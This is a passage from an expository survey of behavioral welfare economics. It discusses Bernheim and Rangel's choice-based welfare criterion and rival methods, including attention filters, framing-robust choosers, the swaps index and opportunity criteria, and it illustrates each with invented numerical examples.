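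A gap between q and p doesn't show which valuation is wrong, or whether either is. The two descriptions might draw a participant's attention to different things she cares about. So the researchers also test whether participants understand compound interest. If a participant fails, they have grounds to exclude p, her valuation of the complex asset, and to treat q as authoritative.

The expected loss from misunderstanding the complex asset grows with the square of the gap between what a person would pay for the simple asset and what he would pay for the complex one. In an invented example, Norman would pay $18 for the simple asset but only $14 for the complex one, and the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $5 to $25. He makes a mistake if the price falls between $14 and $18, which has a one in five chance. The mistake loses him $2 on average, so his expected loss is 40 cents. If he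 would pay only $10 for the complex asset, both the chance of a mistake and the average loss double, so his expected loss rises to $1.60.

The researchers compared groups given different kinds of instruction, including a control group. The main course substantially improved participants' understanding of compound interest, and they reported using what they had learned. They also valued the complex assets more highly, which should correct the common tendency to underestimate compounding. Yet their welfare did not improve overall. The instruction improved their knowledge, but only the motivational rhetoric affected their valuations, and it did so indiscriminately.

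Suppose the course in the example adds $4 to everyone's valuation of the complex asset. Norman now values it correctly, at $18. But Norma, who already valued both assets at $18, will now pay $22 for the complex one, and her expected loss rises from zero to 40 cents. Together they are no better off, although the average valuation has moved in the direction the teachers wanted.

This is better evidence for an exclusion than the tax study offers, but it still depends on several assumptions. Participants must understand the simple description and care only about when they receive money and how much. If the word "investment" appeals to someone for its own sake, the two assets are no longer equivalent to her. A participant may also fail a general test on compound interest yet have a good idea of what this asset will pay. If her valuation of the simple asset changes between settings, q becomes a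 range.

The assets are artificial, and we can learn little about retirement saving from the size of the losses. Bernheim replies that the purpose is to compare kinds of instruction. A course that doesn't improve decisions where the lesson plainly applies is unlikely to improve harder ones, except by accident.

### When nearly every choice is suspect

People choose most things as a means to something else. Even fruit may matter to Norma only for the satisfaction it brings. A critic could therefore argue that nearly all choices express indirect judgments, and that human reasoning is too poor for any of them to count. Bernheim accepts that some form of paternalism would then be unavoidable, but he replies that research has found defects in reasoning only in particular areas. The method depends on this being true, and an analyst has to establish separately for each kind of decision whether the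 reasoning behind it is sound.

An analyst can sometimes judge a policy without relying on her own view of what people should do. In Bernheim's example, Norman knows almost nothing about personal finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would lead him to save 10% of his income without teaching him anything. Both choices are suspect because he would make them without understanding the consequences. Suppose, though, that an adviser explained the consequences without recommending anything, and that Norman understood them and chose to save 8%. If his only options were then nothing and 10%, he would choose 10%. So if advising everyone individually is too expensive, the advertisements are an improvement by his own informed judgment.

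The argument works only if the adviser is as neutral as the example assumes. The financial education study gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants responded to encouragement rather than to what they had learned. An analyst would also have to repeat the exercise with many people, because the same advertisements would harm anyone whose informed choice was to save nothing.

Bernheim and Rangel note that some people, such as young children and people with Alzheimer's disease or severe brain injuries, may not make any informed choices. For these people, they suggest using the choices of others who are otherwise similar but whose decisions are not suspect. The analyst could match people by the choices they make in situations that both groups understand, or by how they react to particular experiences.

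When someone else's choices replace a person's suspect ones, the two people have to be matched on how things feel to them. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone whose anxiety attacks are both very unpleasant and mentally paralysing. A clear-thinking person who has never had an attack would be a poor stand-in, because he might see little point in paying to prevent one. Bernheim and Rangel would instead study how clear-thinking people respond to unpleasant feelings of different strengths, and use this to predict what a clear-thinking person would choose if he had the attacks.

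Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a related method that judges ordinary consumers' choices against those of experts. An analyst might look at which medicines doctors buy for themselves, or how financial professionals invest. But experts may have different tastes from everyone else and misunderstandings of their own. For example, medical training might make doctors hypochondriacs.

Using one person's choices to decide what is good for another looks like the paternalism that a choice-based method was supposed to avoid. Bernheim and Rangel concede that their framework leaves a role for paternalism in these extreme cases. The planner has to follow what similar people choose rather than impose her own idea of a good life, but she still decides who counts as similar. Two people can agree in every choice that both understand and still disagree about the one in question, especially if they construct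 their preferences only when they face it. The analyst can check her verdict about Norma by letting Norma look inside the boxes, but there may be no such check for someone with advanced dementia.

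## Other criteria computed from the same choices

If a person makes the same mistake every time and nobody detects it, P* will rank her options according to the mistake. Several economists have tried to learn more from the same choices by making assumptions about how people choose. Most of their methods again assume a true preference, which Bernheim and Rangel wanted to avoid.

### Options that go unnoticed

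Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, study people who pick the best of the options they notice. If analysts could assume anything about attention, they could reconcile any choice with any ranking by claiming that the person ignored everything she didn't choose. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing an option a person doesn't notice does not change which options she notices, and they call attention that meets this condition an attention filter. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results meets it, because removing a link from the second page leaves the first page unchanged.

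This condition lets an analyst infer some preferences. Suppose a person picks x, but picks something else once y is removed. She must have noticed y, or its removal would have made no difference. She chose x anyway, so she prefers x to y. The model also assumes that her true preference is transitive, so the analyst can link these inferences.

The diner in the earlier example chooses fish over pasta, pasta over soup, soup over fish, and fish from the full menu. P* ranks fish above pasta and pasta above soup. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that a diner with this pattern of choices may like soup best. She would make these choices if she ranked soup first, fish second and pasta third, but overlooked the soup whenever pasta was on the menu.

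| Menu | What she notices | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and pasta | Fish and pasta | Fish |
| Pasta and soup | Pasta | Pasta |
| Fish and soup | Fish and soup | Soup |
| All three | Fish and pasta | Fish |

This reproduces all four of her choices. It also meets the condition on attention, because soup is the only dish she ever overlooks, and if it is removed from a menu where she overlooks it, she still notices the same dishes.

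P* may rank pasta above soup even when soup is her favourite dish and pasta her least favourite. She never chooses soup when pasta is available, but only because she never notices the soup on those menus. Unanimous choices can therefore reflect a constant error, which observing more of her choices from the same menus would not reveal.

Her choices are also consistent with truly ranking fish first, pasta second and soup third, but overlooking the fish when soup is the only other dish. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept a ranking only if every explanation of this kind supports it. For the diner, the only ranking that passes is fish above pasta. Taking pasta off the full menu changes her choice from fish to soup, so she must have noticed the pasta when it was there and preferred the fish.

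In another of their examples, the attention model and P* give opposite rankings. A supermarket stocks some or all of four products, and a customer's true order of preference is chocolate, popcorn, nuts, crackers. She visits only the first of two aisles, which holds two products. The shop always puts crackers and nuts in the first aisle when it has them. Popcorn and crackers come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and chocolate goes in the first aisle only if there is room left after the other products have been placed.

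When the shop has all four products, she sees crackers and nuts and takes the nuts. If the crackers sell out, popcorn moves into the first aisle and she takes it. If the nuts sell out too, she sees popcorn and chocolate and takes the chocolate. She never buys popcorn when the shop has crackers, because the popcorn is then in the second aisle. When the shop has only crackers and popcorn, she buys crackers. P* therefore ranks crackers above popcorn, the reverse of her true preference.

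The attention model gives the right answer here. Removing the crackers changed her choice from nuts to popcorn, so she prefers nuts to crackers. Removing the nuts then changed her choice from popcorn to chocolate, so she prefers popcorn to nuts and, by transitivity, to crackers.

Bernheim and Rangel could reply that she misunderstood what was on offer, so the analyst should exclude the choices she made when something was in the second aisle. That would remove the false ranking, but no choice between popcorn and crackers would remain, because the two never appear in the first aisle together. The analyst could still see that she takes popcorn over nuts and nuts over crackers, but P* is not always transitive, so these choices would not settle how popcorn compares with crackers.

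The attention model infers preferences from choices that change when an unchosen option is removed. The choices of someone who satisfies the weak axiom never change in this way. P* would give her a complete ranking, but the attention model cannot rank any options for her, because she may have noticed every option or only the ones she chose.

The model can also be wrong if removing an unnoticed option affects attention. On a crowded shelf, taking away a jar that a shopper has overlooked might help her spot another. If she then buys the second jar, the analyst will wrongly infer that she had seen and rejected the first.

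### The case for modelling how people choose

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue that welfare analysis should start from a model of how people choose. The supermarket example shows the appeal of this approach, since the meaning of a customer's purchases depends on whether she walks down both aisles or only one. Rees-Jones reports that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

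In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the working-paper version of their 2020 article, Goldin and Reck (2018) describe a general form of this approach, which they attribute to a 2012 paper by Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant. The analyst specifies how a person's preferences lead to her choices, including her mistakes, then infers her preferences from her choices. Unlike P*, this method can produce a ranking even when her choices conflict.

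Goldin and Reck object that the welfare conclusions often depend on which of several competing models the analyst picks, and that the analyst may not be able to tell from behaviour which one is right. They add that in some cases even a complete model isn't enough to recover preferences.

In the attraction effect, for example, a shopper chooses x over y but switches to y when the shop adds a decoy, d, that she never buys. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that she may have preferred y all along and noticed it only when the decoy was there, in which case she is better off with y. But perhaps she noticed y both times and the decoy merely made it look like a bargain. She may then well be better off with x. P* ranks both x and y above d but does not rank x against y.

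If the preferences an analyst infers from someone's choices using the attention model form a cycle, the person doesn't choose the way the model assumes. Masatlioglu and colleagues construct an example in which someone eliminates options by one criterion and picks from the rest by another. But many models can pass the same test, so passing it is weak evidence for any one of them.

Bernheim and Rangel say it is often hard to find a coherent explanation of inconsistent choices that is also a convincing basis for judging welfare. Their method doesn't need one, which is an advantage when nobody understands the process behind the choices. But an analyst who counts a choice under P* still treats every available option the person didn't take as one she rejected, which makes sense only if she noticed it. An analyst using P* needs evidence of inattention before discarding a choice, while one using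 an attention model assumes a particular form of inattention and corrects for it.

### Learning about attention from prices

*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* shows how much such an assumption can add. In its model, everyone has the same income and taste for a good, but each person ignores the good if its price reaches her own limit. In an invented example with 100 people, 80 buy the good at $10 and 50 at $20. At any price below $40, some people buy it, but at $40 nobody does.

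Since everyone has the same taste, sales at prices below $40 can fall only because fewer people notice the good. If some people would notice it at any price, then it is worth $40 to everyone, because nobody buys it at $40.

Now suppose the price rises from $10 to $20. The 50 people who keep buying each lose $10. In a standard analysis, everyone notices the good and tastes differ, so the good was worth between $10 and $20 to the 30 people who stop buying, and each of them loses at most $10. In the attention model, those 30 people have stopped considering a good worth $40 to them that they used to buy for $10, so each of them loses $30. The total loss is $1,400, compared with at most $800 in the standard analysis.

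The paper proves that losses from a price rise are generally larger in the attention model. It also proves that any purchases that fit a common version of the standard model, in which income doesn't affect demand, fit the attention model too. Such purchases therefore cannot show which estimate of the loss is right.

P* would give the same result as the standard analysis here. Someone who ignores the good at $20 turns it down whenever it is offered at that price, so P* ranks keeping the $20 above having the good. If the good is worth $40 to her, this is another constant error, and no inconsistency in her choices reveals it. But the assumption that everyone has the same taste is strong, and the paper acknowledges that real consumers probably differ in both taste and attention.

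### People whose choices do not change with the frame

To use P*, an analyst needs to know what a person would choose under every ancillary condition that counts. In most records, each person chooses only once, so Goldin and Reck study groups of people. They imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers share their data if they have to give permission, and 65% do if the company uses the data unless they object.

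Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. The default does not affect which option a customer prefers.
2. Which default a customer faces is unrelated to how she would choose under either one, as when the company assigns defaults at random.
3. A customer who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. The default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so nobody shares her data only when sharing is not the default.

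Under the permission rule, the 40% who share have gone against the default, so by the fourth assumption they would share under either rule. Under the other rule, 35% object, and they would refuse under either rule. The remaining 25% follow the default. Among the 75% whose choices are consistent, the share who prefer to share their data is therefore

40 / (40 + 35) = 53%

The analyst can work this out without knowing which customers are consistent. If the two defaults are the only ancillary conditions, P* would give the same ranking for each consistent customer but no ranking for the 25% who follow the default.

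To include those customers, Goldin and Reck consider a further assumption, consistency independence, under which a person's susceptibility to the frame is unrelated to which option she prefers. With this assumption, 53% of all customers prefer sharing. Without it, the figure could be anywhere from 40%, if no default followers prefer sharing, to 65%, if all of them do.

They think consistency independence is likely to fail in many applications. People may depart from a default only when a lot is at stake for them. If those who dislike sharing their data dislike it only mildly, more of them will accept a default of sharing, so the consistent group will contain too few of them.

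An analyst can investigate this by finding a change that makes people less susceptible to the default without altering what they prefer, such as less time pressure or a simpler way to opt out. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical figures, such a change reduces the share who follow the default from 25% to 5%. Whichever default they face, 45% of customers would then share, up from 40%, and 50% would refuse, up from 35%. Of the 20% of customers who became consistent, only a quarter prefer sharing.

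This also narrows the range for all customers to 45–50%. A regulator who applied the original 53% to everyone would have concluded that most customers want to share their data, when at least half do not.

Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to be in the plan.

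In groups where more employees chose consistently, more also preferred to enrol, so consistency independence is doubtful here too. When the researchers assumed independence only among employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, they estimated that about 71% of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol. Using a model in which people follow the default when little is at stake, they estimated about 56%. These estimates imply that 75% or 69% of the whole workforce preferred to enrol, which is a clear majority at this firm in either case.

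The third assumption leaves the method open to the same constant errors as P*. If present bias keeps an employee out of the plan under both defaults, Goldin and Reck's method counts her as preferring to stay out. They acknowledge that their method corrects only for mistakes caused by the frame they observe.

The fourth assumption also matters because, without it, a majority can choose one option under every frame even though most people prefer the other. In a hypothetical population, 10% of people always choose A, 45% choose A only under the first of two frames, and 45% only under the second. Under each frame, 55% choose A. But if everyone whose choice depends on the frame prefers B, 90% of people prefer B.

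Some people will think that those who follow the default have no preference worth recovering. Goldin and Reck note that, on this view, the analysis ends with the consistent group and needs no further assumptions.

### The ranking closest to what a person chooses

Another approach is to find the ranking that comes closest to fitting all of a person's choices and treat the choices that don't fit as mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose doing this with the swaps index. For each possible ranking, the analyst counts how many of the available options in each choice rank above the one the person took. The best ranking has the lowest average count, and that average measures how inconsistent the person's choices are.

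Suppose a person picks a over b nine times in ten. If the analyst ranks a first, the person passed up a better option in one choice out of ten, so the average is 0.1. If the analyst ranks b first, the average is 0.9. The index therefore ranks a above b. If all ten choices count, P* does not rank them.

The swaps index also measures how bad a mistake is. Choosing the second-best of ten dishes adds one to a person's count, while choosing the worst adds nine. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* contrasts this with an earlier measure based on the largest set of choices that fit a single ranking. Under that measure, a choice that doesn't fit counts the same whether the person took the second-best dish or the worst. But in its basic form the swaps index treats every step down the ranking as an equal loss, so taking a ruinous loan instead of the next option up counts the same as taking a slightly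 worse wine instead of the next one up.

If the diner faces each menu once, the ranking fish, pasta, soup has a total count of one, because she took soup when she could have had fish. Every other ranking has a higher total, so the index selects this one. If she instead faces the menu of fish and soup three times and takes soup each time, the total for fish, pasta, soup rises to three, while the total for soup, fish, pasta stays at two. The index then ranks soup first, although she still chooses the same dish from each menu. The ranking it selects can therefore depend on how often the restaurant offers each menu, whereas P* is the same in both cases.

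Apesteguia and Ballester intend the index both to identify the ranking and to measure the welfare lost through inconsistency. Lu and Netzer discuss Apesteguia and Ballester's result that the index recovers a person's true preference for a large class of models of imperfect choice. They extend the index to consumers who choose among bundles of goods and find that the result still holds under a condition that only some models meet.

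With only two options, the index ranks them correctly when the person picks the better one more than half the time. That is plausible if her mistakes are occasional slips, but not if the options are usually presented in a confusing way. The index, like the preponderance rule, can then contradict the few choices she understood.

### Unanimity among conflicting rankings

Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman suggested in 2007 that a person who chooses inconsistently may hold several conflicting rankings at once and choose by compromising between them. According to Bernheim and Rangel, Green and Hojman would call one option better than another only if all these rankings agree. This criterion resembles the unanimity in Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 3, but Green and Hojman infer the rankings to explain the person's choices, and the person may never act on any one ranking alone.

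Bernheim and Rangel object that the unanimity criterion can differ from the standard one even when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose a woman holds three rankings and follows the majority. Two put fish first, pasta second and soup third, and the other has the reverse order. She always takes fish when she can, and takes pasta over soup, so she is better off with fish than with soup under both the standard criterion and P*. The unanimity criterion does not rank fish above soup, because one of her rankings puts soup first.

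If she is torn between these rankings, it may be reasonable to leave the question open. But someone with a single ranking would make the same choices, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether she is torn.

The table compares the assumptions behind each method and the conditions under which it gives no ranking or a wrong one.

| Method | What it assumes | When it gives no ranking | When it can be wrong |
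|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Every choice in the domain deserves to count | Choices conflict | The person repeats a mistake that nobody detects |
| Attention filter | A stable ranking, and attention that doesn't change when an unnoticed option disappears | Choices are fully consistent, or possible explanations disagree | Attention works differently, or something else explains the choices |
| Price-based attention | Everyone has the same taste and income, and ignores goods above a personal price limit | Nobody notices the good at high prices, which leaves only a range for the loss | Tastes differ |
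| Consistent choosers | Choices that don't change with the frame reveal preferences, and the frame pushes everyone the same way | For people whose choices follow the frame, unless the analyst assumes more | People make the same mistake under every frame, or those who follow it differ from the rest |
| Swaps index | People choose better options more often than worse ones | Two rankings fit equally well | Mistakes outnumber sound choices |
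| Unanimity among rankings | Choices are a compromise between rankings the person holds at once | The rankings disagree, even if choices are consistent | The person doesn't hold the rankings the analyst infers |

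## Whether choices can carry authority with no preference behind them

Most of P*'s rivals assume that a person has a true preference and treat her choices as evidence of it, which easily explains why choices matter for welfare. P* doesn't assume one. If a person has no ranking until she has to choose, her choices can't reveal one, and a planner may reasonably ask why he should follow them.

This doubt would remain even if choices were consistent. Bernheim cites work by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti showing that the choices of someone who works down a checklist satisfy the weak axiom. A flat-hunter might keep only the flats with a lift, then only those with a garden, and so on until one is left. Her choices look like those of someone maximizing utility, though she never weighs one flat against another.

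In the same 2008 paper, Bernheim offers three possible reasons for deferring to choices. Choices may be good proxies for well-being. A general policy of deference may lead to better government, and so to greater well-being. Or choice may be compelling in itself.

The first reason still puts something behind the choices, though it is experience rather than a ranking. The second is a good reason for officials to leave people alone, but it doesn't show that what people chose was better for them. Only the third works with nothing behind the choice, and Bernheim gives no argument for it. Under the third, respecting Norma's choice most naturally means letting her order her own lunch. A planner who orders for her based on what she picked last week still needs a reason to think that copying her choice is good for her.

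### Choosing and advising for the same purpose

Bernheim gives such a reason in his 2016 paper, starting from the idea of constructed preference. He says that at a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work, worried about a family conflict, enjoying a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but have no overall feeling that sums these up. He weighs them against one another only when he has to, for example to make a choice or answer a question about his well-being. The weights may depend on what the occasion brings to mind.

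On this view, none of these overall judgments is the true one, so an analyst must decide which to use. Bernheim would ask what purpose each judgment served. A policy adviser wants to select the option that most benefits the people affected. When Norma chooses for herself, she weighs her experience for that same purpose. Her choice of a salad over a sandwich is therefore the kind of judgment the adviser needs, and she knows better than anyone how her experiences feel.

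This argument allows Norma's answers to vary. If she takes the salad in one setting and the sandwich in another, she has given two answers, and P* leaves the pair unranked. The argument also explains why an analyst may exclude a misinformed choice, such as Norma's choice of the yellow box.

### Why happiness surveys lack the match

People also construct their answers to happiness surveys, but Bernheim argues that they do so for a different purpose. A respondent is choosing words, not the outcome they describe, and her reasons are hard to know. She may want to sound cheerful or to finish quickly. In pilot surveys he ran with James Andreoni, one group predicted how happy they would feel after an adverse event, and another predicted how happy they would say they were. The second group gave significantly higher figures, which suggests that people expect survey answers to overstate happiness.

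Even if everyone answers honestly, researchers have to decide what standard respondents should apply. If respondents should weigh things as they would when choosing, the survey is an indirect way of learning about choices. Otherwise, researchers must specify another standard and find ordinary words that lead people to apply it.

A question about "life satisfaction" may cover more of a person's life than one about happiness, but the word "satisfaction" affects how she weighs the parts. If Norma's parents told her how satisfied she must feel whenever she finished something difficult, she may associate satisfaction with effort. At a party she might choose wine and judge herself better off with it, yet truthfully say that soda would be more satisfying because choosing it would take willpower.

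Surveys have a further difficulty with time. Let uₜ be how good a person's experience is at time t. Her overall judgment of her prospects is

Uₜ = A(uₜ, uₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₂, …)

where A is the rule she uses to weigh different times against one another. Some researchers contact people at intervals to ask how they feel at that moment. At best, this reveals each u but nothing about A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one job would give a woman ratings of 6, 6 and 6 over three years, and another would give her 3, 7 and 9. The second job has the higher total, 19 against 18. But if she gives each year half the weight of the year before, the first job is worth more, 10.5 against 8.75. The ratings alone don't show which job is better for her.

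Asking how she feels about the future doesn't solve this, because hope and dread already affect how she feels now. Bernheim says he wouldn't know how to ask even another economist for Uₜ, except by asking about choices.

His argument is strongest against these momentary ratings and weaker against a survey that asks people which of two lives would be better for them, since that is close to the adviser's question. Choices can have side motives too, as when someone buys a car to impress the neighbours. So choices and survey answers seem to differ only in degree.

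### Duty, habit and concern for others

Bernheim's argument also assumes that people choose in order to benefit themselves, which isn't always true. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you help because you think it is right, even if it makes you worse off. Suppose a woman promised her mother she would visit her uncle every Sunday, and she always chooses the visit over a concert she would enjoy more. P* ranks the visit above the concert, although she isn't choosing it for her own benefit.

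*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account of such cases. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that reflects everything a person considers relevant, which can include promises and other people's needs. He concludes that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences. Preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people usually want what benefits them and have reasonable beliefs about what that is. But they can be poor evidence when people hold false beliefs or knowingly act against their own interests. The woman's visits are therefore poor evidence of what is good for her, yet Bernheim's test for suspect choices would not exclude them, because she understands her options.

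Bernheim could reply that a person's benefit includes whatever she counts as good. He considers it an advantage of a choice-based method that it judges people by their own idea of a good life. But if everything a person deliberately chooses benefits her by definition, the claim that she chooses for the same purpose as the adviser has little content.

The broad definition can also lead economists to count benefits twice. Suppose a mother would pay $60 for her son to receive $100. Adding the two figures gives a benefit of $160. She might be willing to pay the $60 because his good fortune improves her own life, or simply because she wants the money for his sake. The total may be right in the first case, but in the second it counts part of his gain twice.

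Habit raises a different problem because a person acting from habit may not be weighing anything up. Bernheim allows that people sometimes choose by a rule of thumb they worked out earlier. Suppose a commuter always takes the 8:05 train because the 8:20 used to run late. If she doesn't know that the 8:20 is now punctual, the analyst can exclude her choice. If she knows but has never reconsidered, she isn't misunderstanding anything, so her choice counts, even though it rests on a judgment she made when the 8:20 still ran late.

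In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) suggests a way to deal with duty. She uses "welfare" for whatever measure analysts use to take account of a policy's effects on individuals. This measure need not capture what is truly good for them. Analysts can then defer to people's own views out of respect for their autonomy, or to remain neutral between ideas of the good life. On this reading, the Sunday visits count because the decision is the woman's to make. This position is coherent, but P* then measures what people want, which may differ from what would make their lives go better.

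### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to preference purification, their term for correcting inconsistent choices towards what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. One of their examples is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who had been given a coffee mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why being given the mug first should more than double its value, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

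According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences that don't depend on the setting, and the shell distorts how they turn into choices. Psychologists can explain the distortions, but nobody has explained how the agent reasons or why its preferences are consistent. Kahneman had already pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

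Infante and colleagues develop the objection with a thought experiment about Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who advocate "nudging" people towards better choices, regard a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like Joe.

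1. SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake and fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy them.
2. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he is drawn to whichever is more prominent.
3. His knowledge settles the choice only if there is a correct way to weigh enjoyment against health. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there always is.
4. If his reasoning leaves the choice open, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following his inclination.

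SuperReasoner may therefore take cake one day and fruit the next, as Joe does. The cafeteria would learn nothing about Joe's preferences from an arbitrary fixed ranking that SuperReasoner invented only to satisfy someone who thinks rationality requires one.

The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy from a more expensive supplier are probably making a mistake, because we can safely assume that buyers prefer lower prices. There is no such external standard for judging Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

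*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. The paper argues that an analyst who relies on structural rationality can purify preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. This helps against the complaint about psychology, but Joe's attitudes might fit together equally well whether he ranks cake or fruit first.

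### Whether the critique applies to P*

P* itself doesn't fit Infante and colleagues' description of Bernheim and Rangel's method as similar to purification. If all Joe's choices count, P* leaves cake and fruit unranked, which is reasonable if even SuperReasoner can't decide between them. Sugden conceded in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) that accepting conflicts in this way does not invoke an inner rational agent, and that he had been unfair to call this part of the method "rather unhelpful" in his 2018 book.

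Thoma explains why choices that agree across settings can still support a ranking. In her account, people start with desires about features such as taste, health and cost, rather than with a ranking of snacks. These desires may be too imprecise to determine a single ranking. Unless there is clear evidence of a mistake, she treats each choice as a permissible way of weighing the desires. If someone never chooses one snack when another is available, that suggests the other serves their desires better however they weigh them.

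In this invented example, each snack has scores for taste and health. A customer's total for a snack is the weighted average of its two scores. She gives taste a weight of 0.4 when she sees a poster about health and 0.7 when she sees a dessert display, and the remaining weight goes to health.

| Snack | Taste | Health | Total with the poster | Total with the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
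| Cake | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Biscuit | 5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

P* ranks the apple and the cake above the biscuit but does not rank those two against each other. This result does not require an inner agent with a complete ranking, but it does depend on which settings the domain includes. If a third setting reduced the weight on taste to 0.1, she would take the biscuit over the cake, and P* would no longer rank the biscuit against the cake. Unanimous choices show that an option is better under the weights she uses in the domain, but she might consider other weightings reasonable too.

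The critique has more force against the exclusion of suspect choices. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) responds to Sugden's book. By Sugden's account, Bernheim denies that exclusion requires an inner rational agent, because his idea of error covers only fact or logic, not what people care about for its own sake. Sugden replies that the analyst is still working out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. He accepts this for Norma's boxes, where she has misremembered the fruit, but not for the study of compound interest.

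Sugden objects that a rate of return and a final payment are two descriptions of the same investment, like descriptions in two languages, and that neither is more correct. The researchers' decision to trust the valuation of the stated payment makes sense if Norma works out the final payment and then decides how much it is worth to her now. But someone untrained in finance may not reason this way. Failing a test on compound interest does not show that she had a false belief about the payment, and Sugden regards that inference as elitist.

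Bernheim's paper suggests a further test: whether people who see only the rate will pay to learn the final payment, while people who see the payment will pay nothing to learn the rate. If so, they themselves treat the payment as the more useful description. That would be a good answer to Sugden, and it is plausible because people spend dollars, not rates of return. But researchers would have to show it for each kind of decision.

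Even if Sugden is right, analysts can still use P*. An analyst who keeps both of Norman's valuations concludes that the asset is worth between $14 and $18 to him, rather than exactly $18.

Thoma raises a worry about excluding choices that applies even when the error is obvious. If respect for autonomy requires analysts to defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is unclear why analysts may overrule people who are wrong about the means. This is easier to answer if deference is based on what people know, because Norma is the authority on how pears taste to her but not on what is in the box.

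Sugden's deeper disagreement with Thoma is about the desires themselves. He thinks a person's sense of what matters in life may depend on the setting as much as her choice of snack does. Thoma can allow for some of this, since her account includes imprecise desires. But if a new setting changes what a person wants, and not just how she weighs her desires, it is less clear why one verdict should apply to her in every setting.

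In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that theorists have to state which values they rely on here. One value is that a person's welfare ranking should be the same in every setting. Another, consumer sovereignty, is that whatever she chooses in a setting is best for her in that setting. For Joe, the second value implies that cake is better when cake is at the front and fruit is better when fruit is. The only reason P* doesn't rank cake against fruit is that it requires a ranking to hold in both settings. We cannot tell from Joe's choices which value is right.

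Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes that people help resolve such conflicts by saying which of their choices they endorse. Ferreira argues that these endorsed choices are a better guide to well-being than choices that are merely consistent across settings, partly because they reflect personal values and help people avoid regret. This method would rank options that P* leaves unranked, but it relies on what people say about their choices, so Bernheim's doubts about survey answers apply to it too.

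### Valuing opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden would look at what people are able to choose instead of ranking what they do choose. Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, as Thoma describes it, a person is better off when she keeps every option she had and gains at least one more. Applying the criterion requires no view about which option she would pick or whether her choices would be consistent.

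Sugden addresses his case to citizens, not to a planner, and asks what rules they could agree on when each is thinking of her own interests. A 30-year-old comparing pension plans, for example, doesn't know whether at 75 she will want to go on a cruise, pay for care, help her children buy a home or leave money to a dogs' charity. She can still see that a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one, and a financial adviser can tell her so without judging how she ought to live.

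The criterion avoids the problems of duty and inconsistency because it doesn't depend on interpreting choices. But it can't measure how much someone gains or loses. In the wine example, the price rise shrinks the woman's opportunities, but the criterion doesn't measure her loss, whereas P* gives a range. If the government uses the tax to provide a new service, she loses some options and gains another, and the basic criterion gives no answer. Sugden has extended a related criterion to compare how much opportunity different economic systems provide. Still, Thoma points out that the opportunity criterion is not obviously more helpful than P*, since it also leaves many comparisons open.

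The claim that more options are always better is also less convincing outside the pension example. A woman trying to stop drinking may want the bar near her home to close, and would pay for that to happen. A method based on her choices can count that payment, whereas the opportunity criterion treats the closure as a loss. Thoma also argues that Sugden's criticism of purification isn't enough reason to adopt his alternative, because P* doesn't depend on purified preferences.

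### A presumption that welfare can rebut

Sunstein disagrees with Bernheim from the opposite direction. In an article also titled *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) proposes that regulators start from a presumption in favour of choices that mainly affect the chooser, if she is well informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. The presumption no longer holds if the choice would make her life go badly enough.

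He considers Bernheim's two reasons for deferring to people's judgments separately. The first is that people know best how their experiences feel. This is a claim about knowledge, so evidence can weaken it. A person choosing now has to predict how she will feel later, and an outsider may sometimes predict better. In one of his examples, a car buyer turns down a $75 safety package with a rear-view camera. She knows how she feels about spending the money, but she may not know how much the camera would improve her driving. The second reason is that people's lives are their own. This appeal to autonomy could justify respecting her decision even if the camera would have been better for her.

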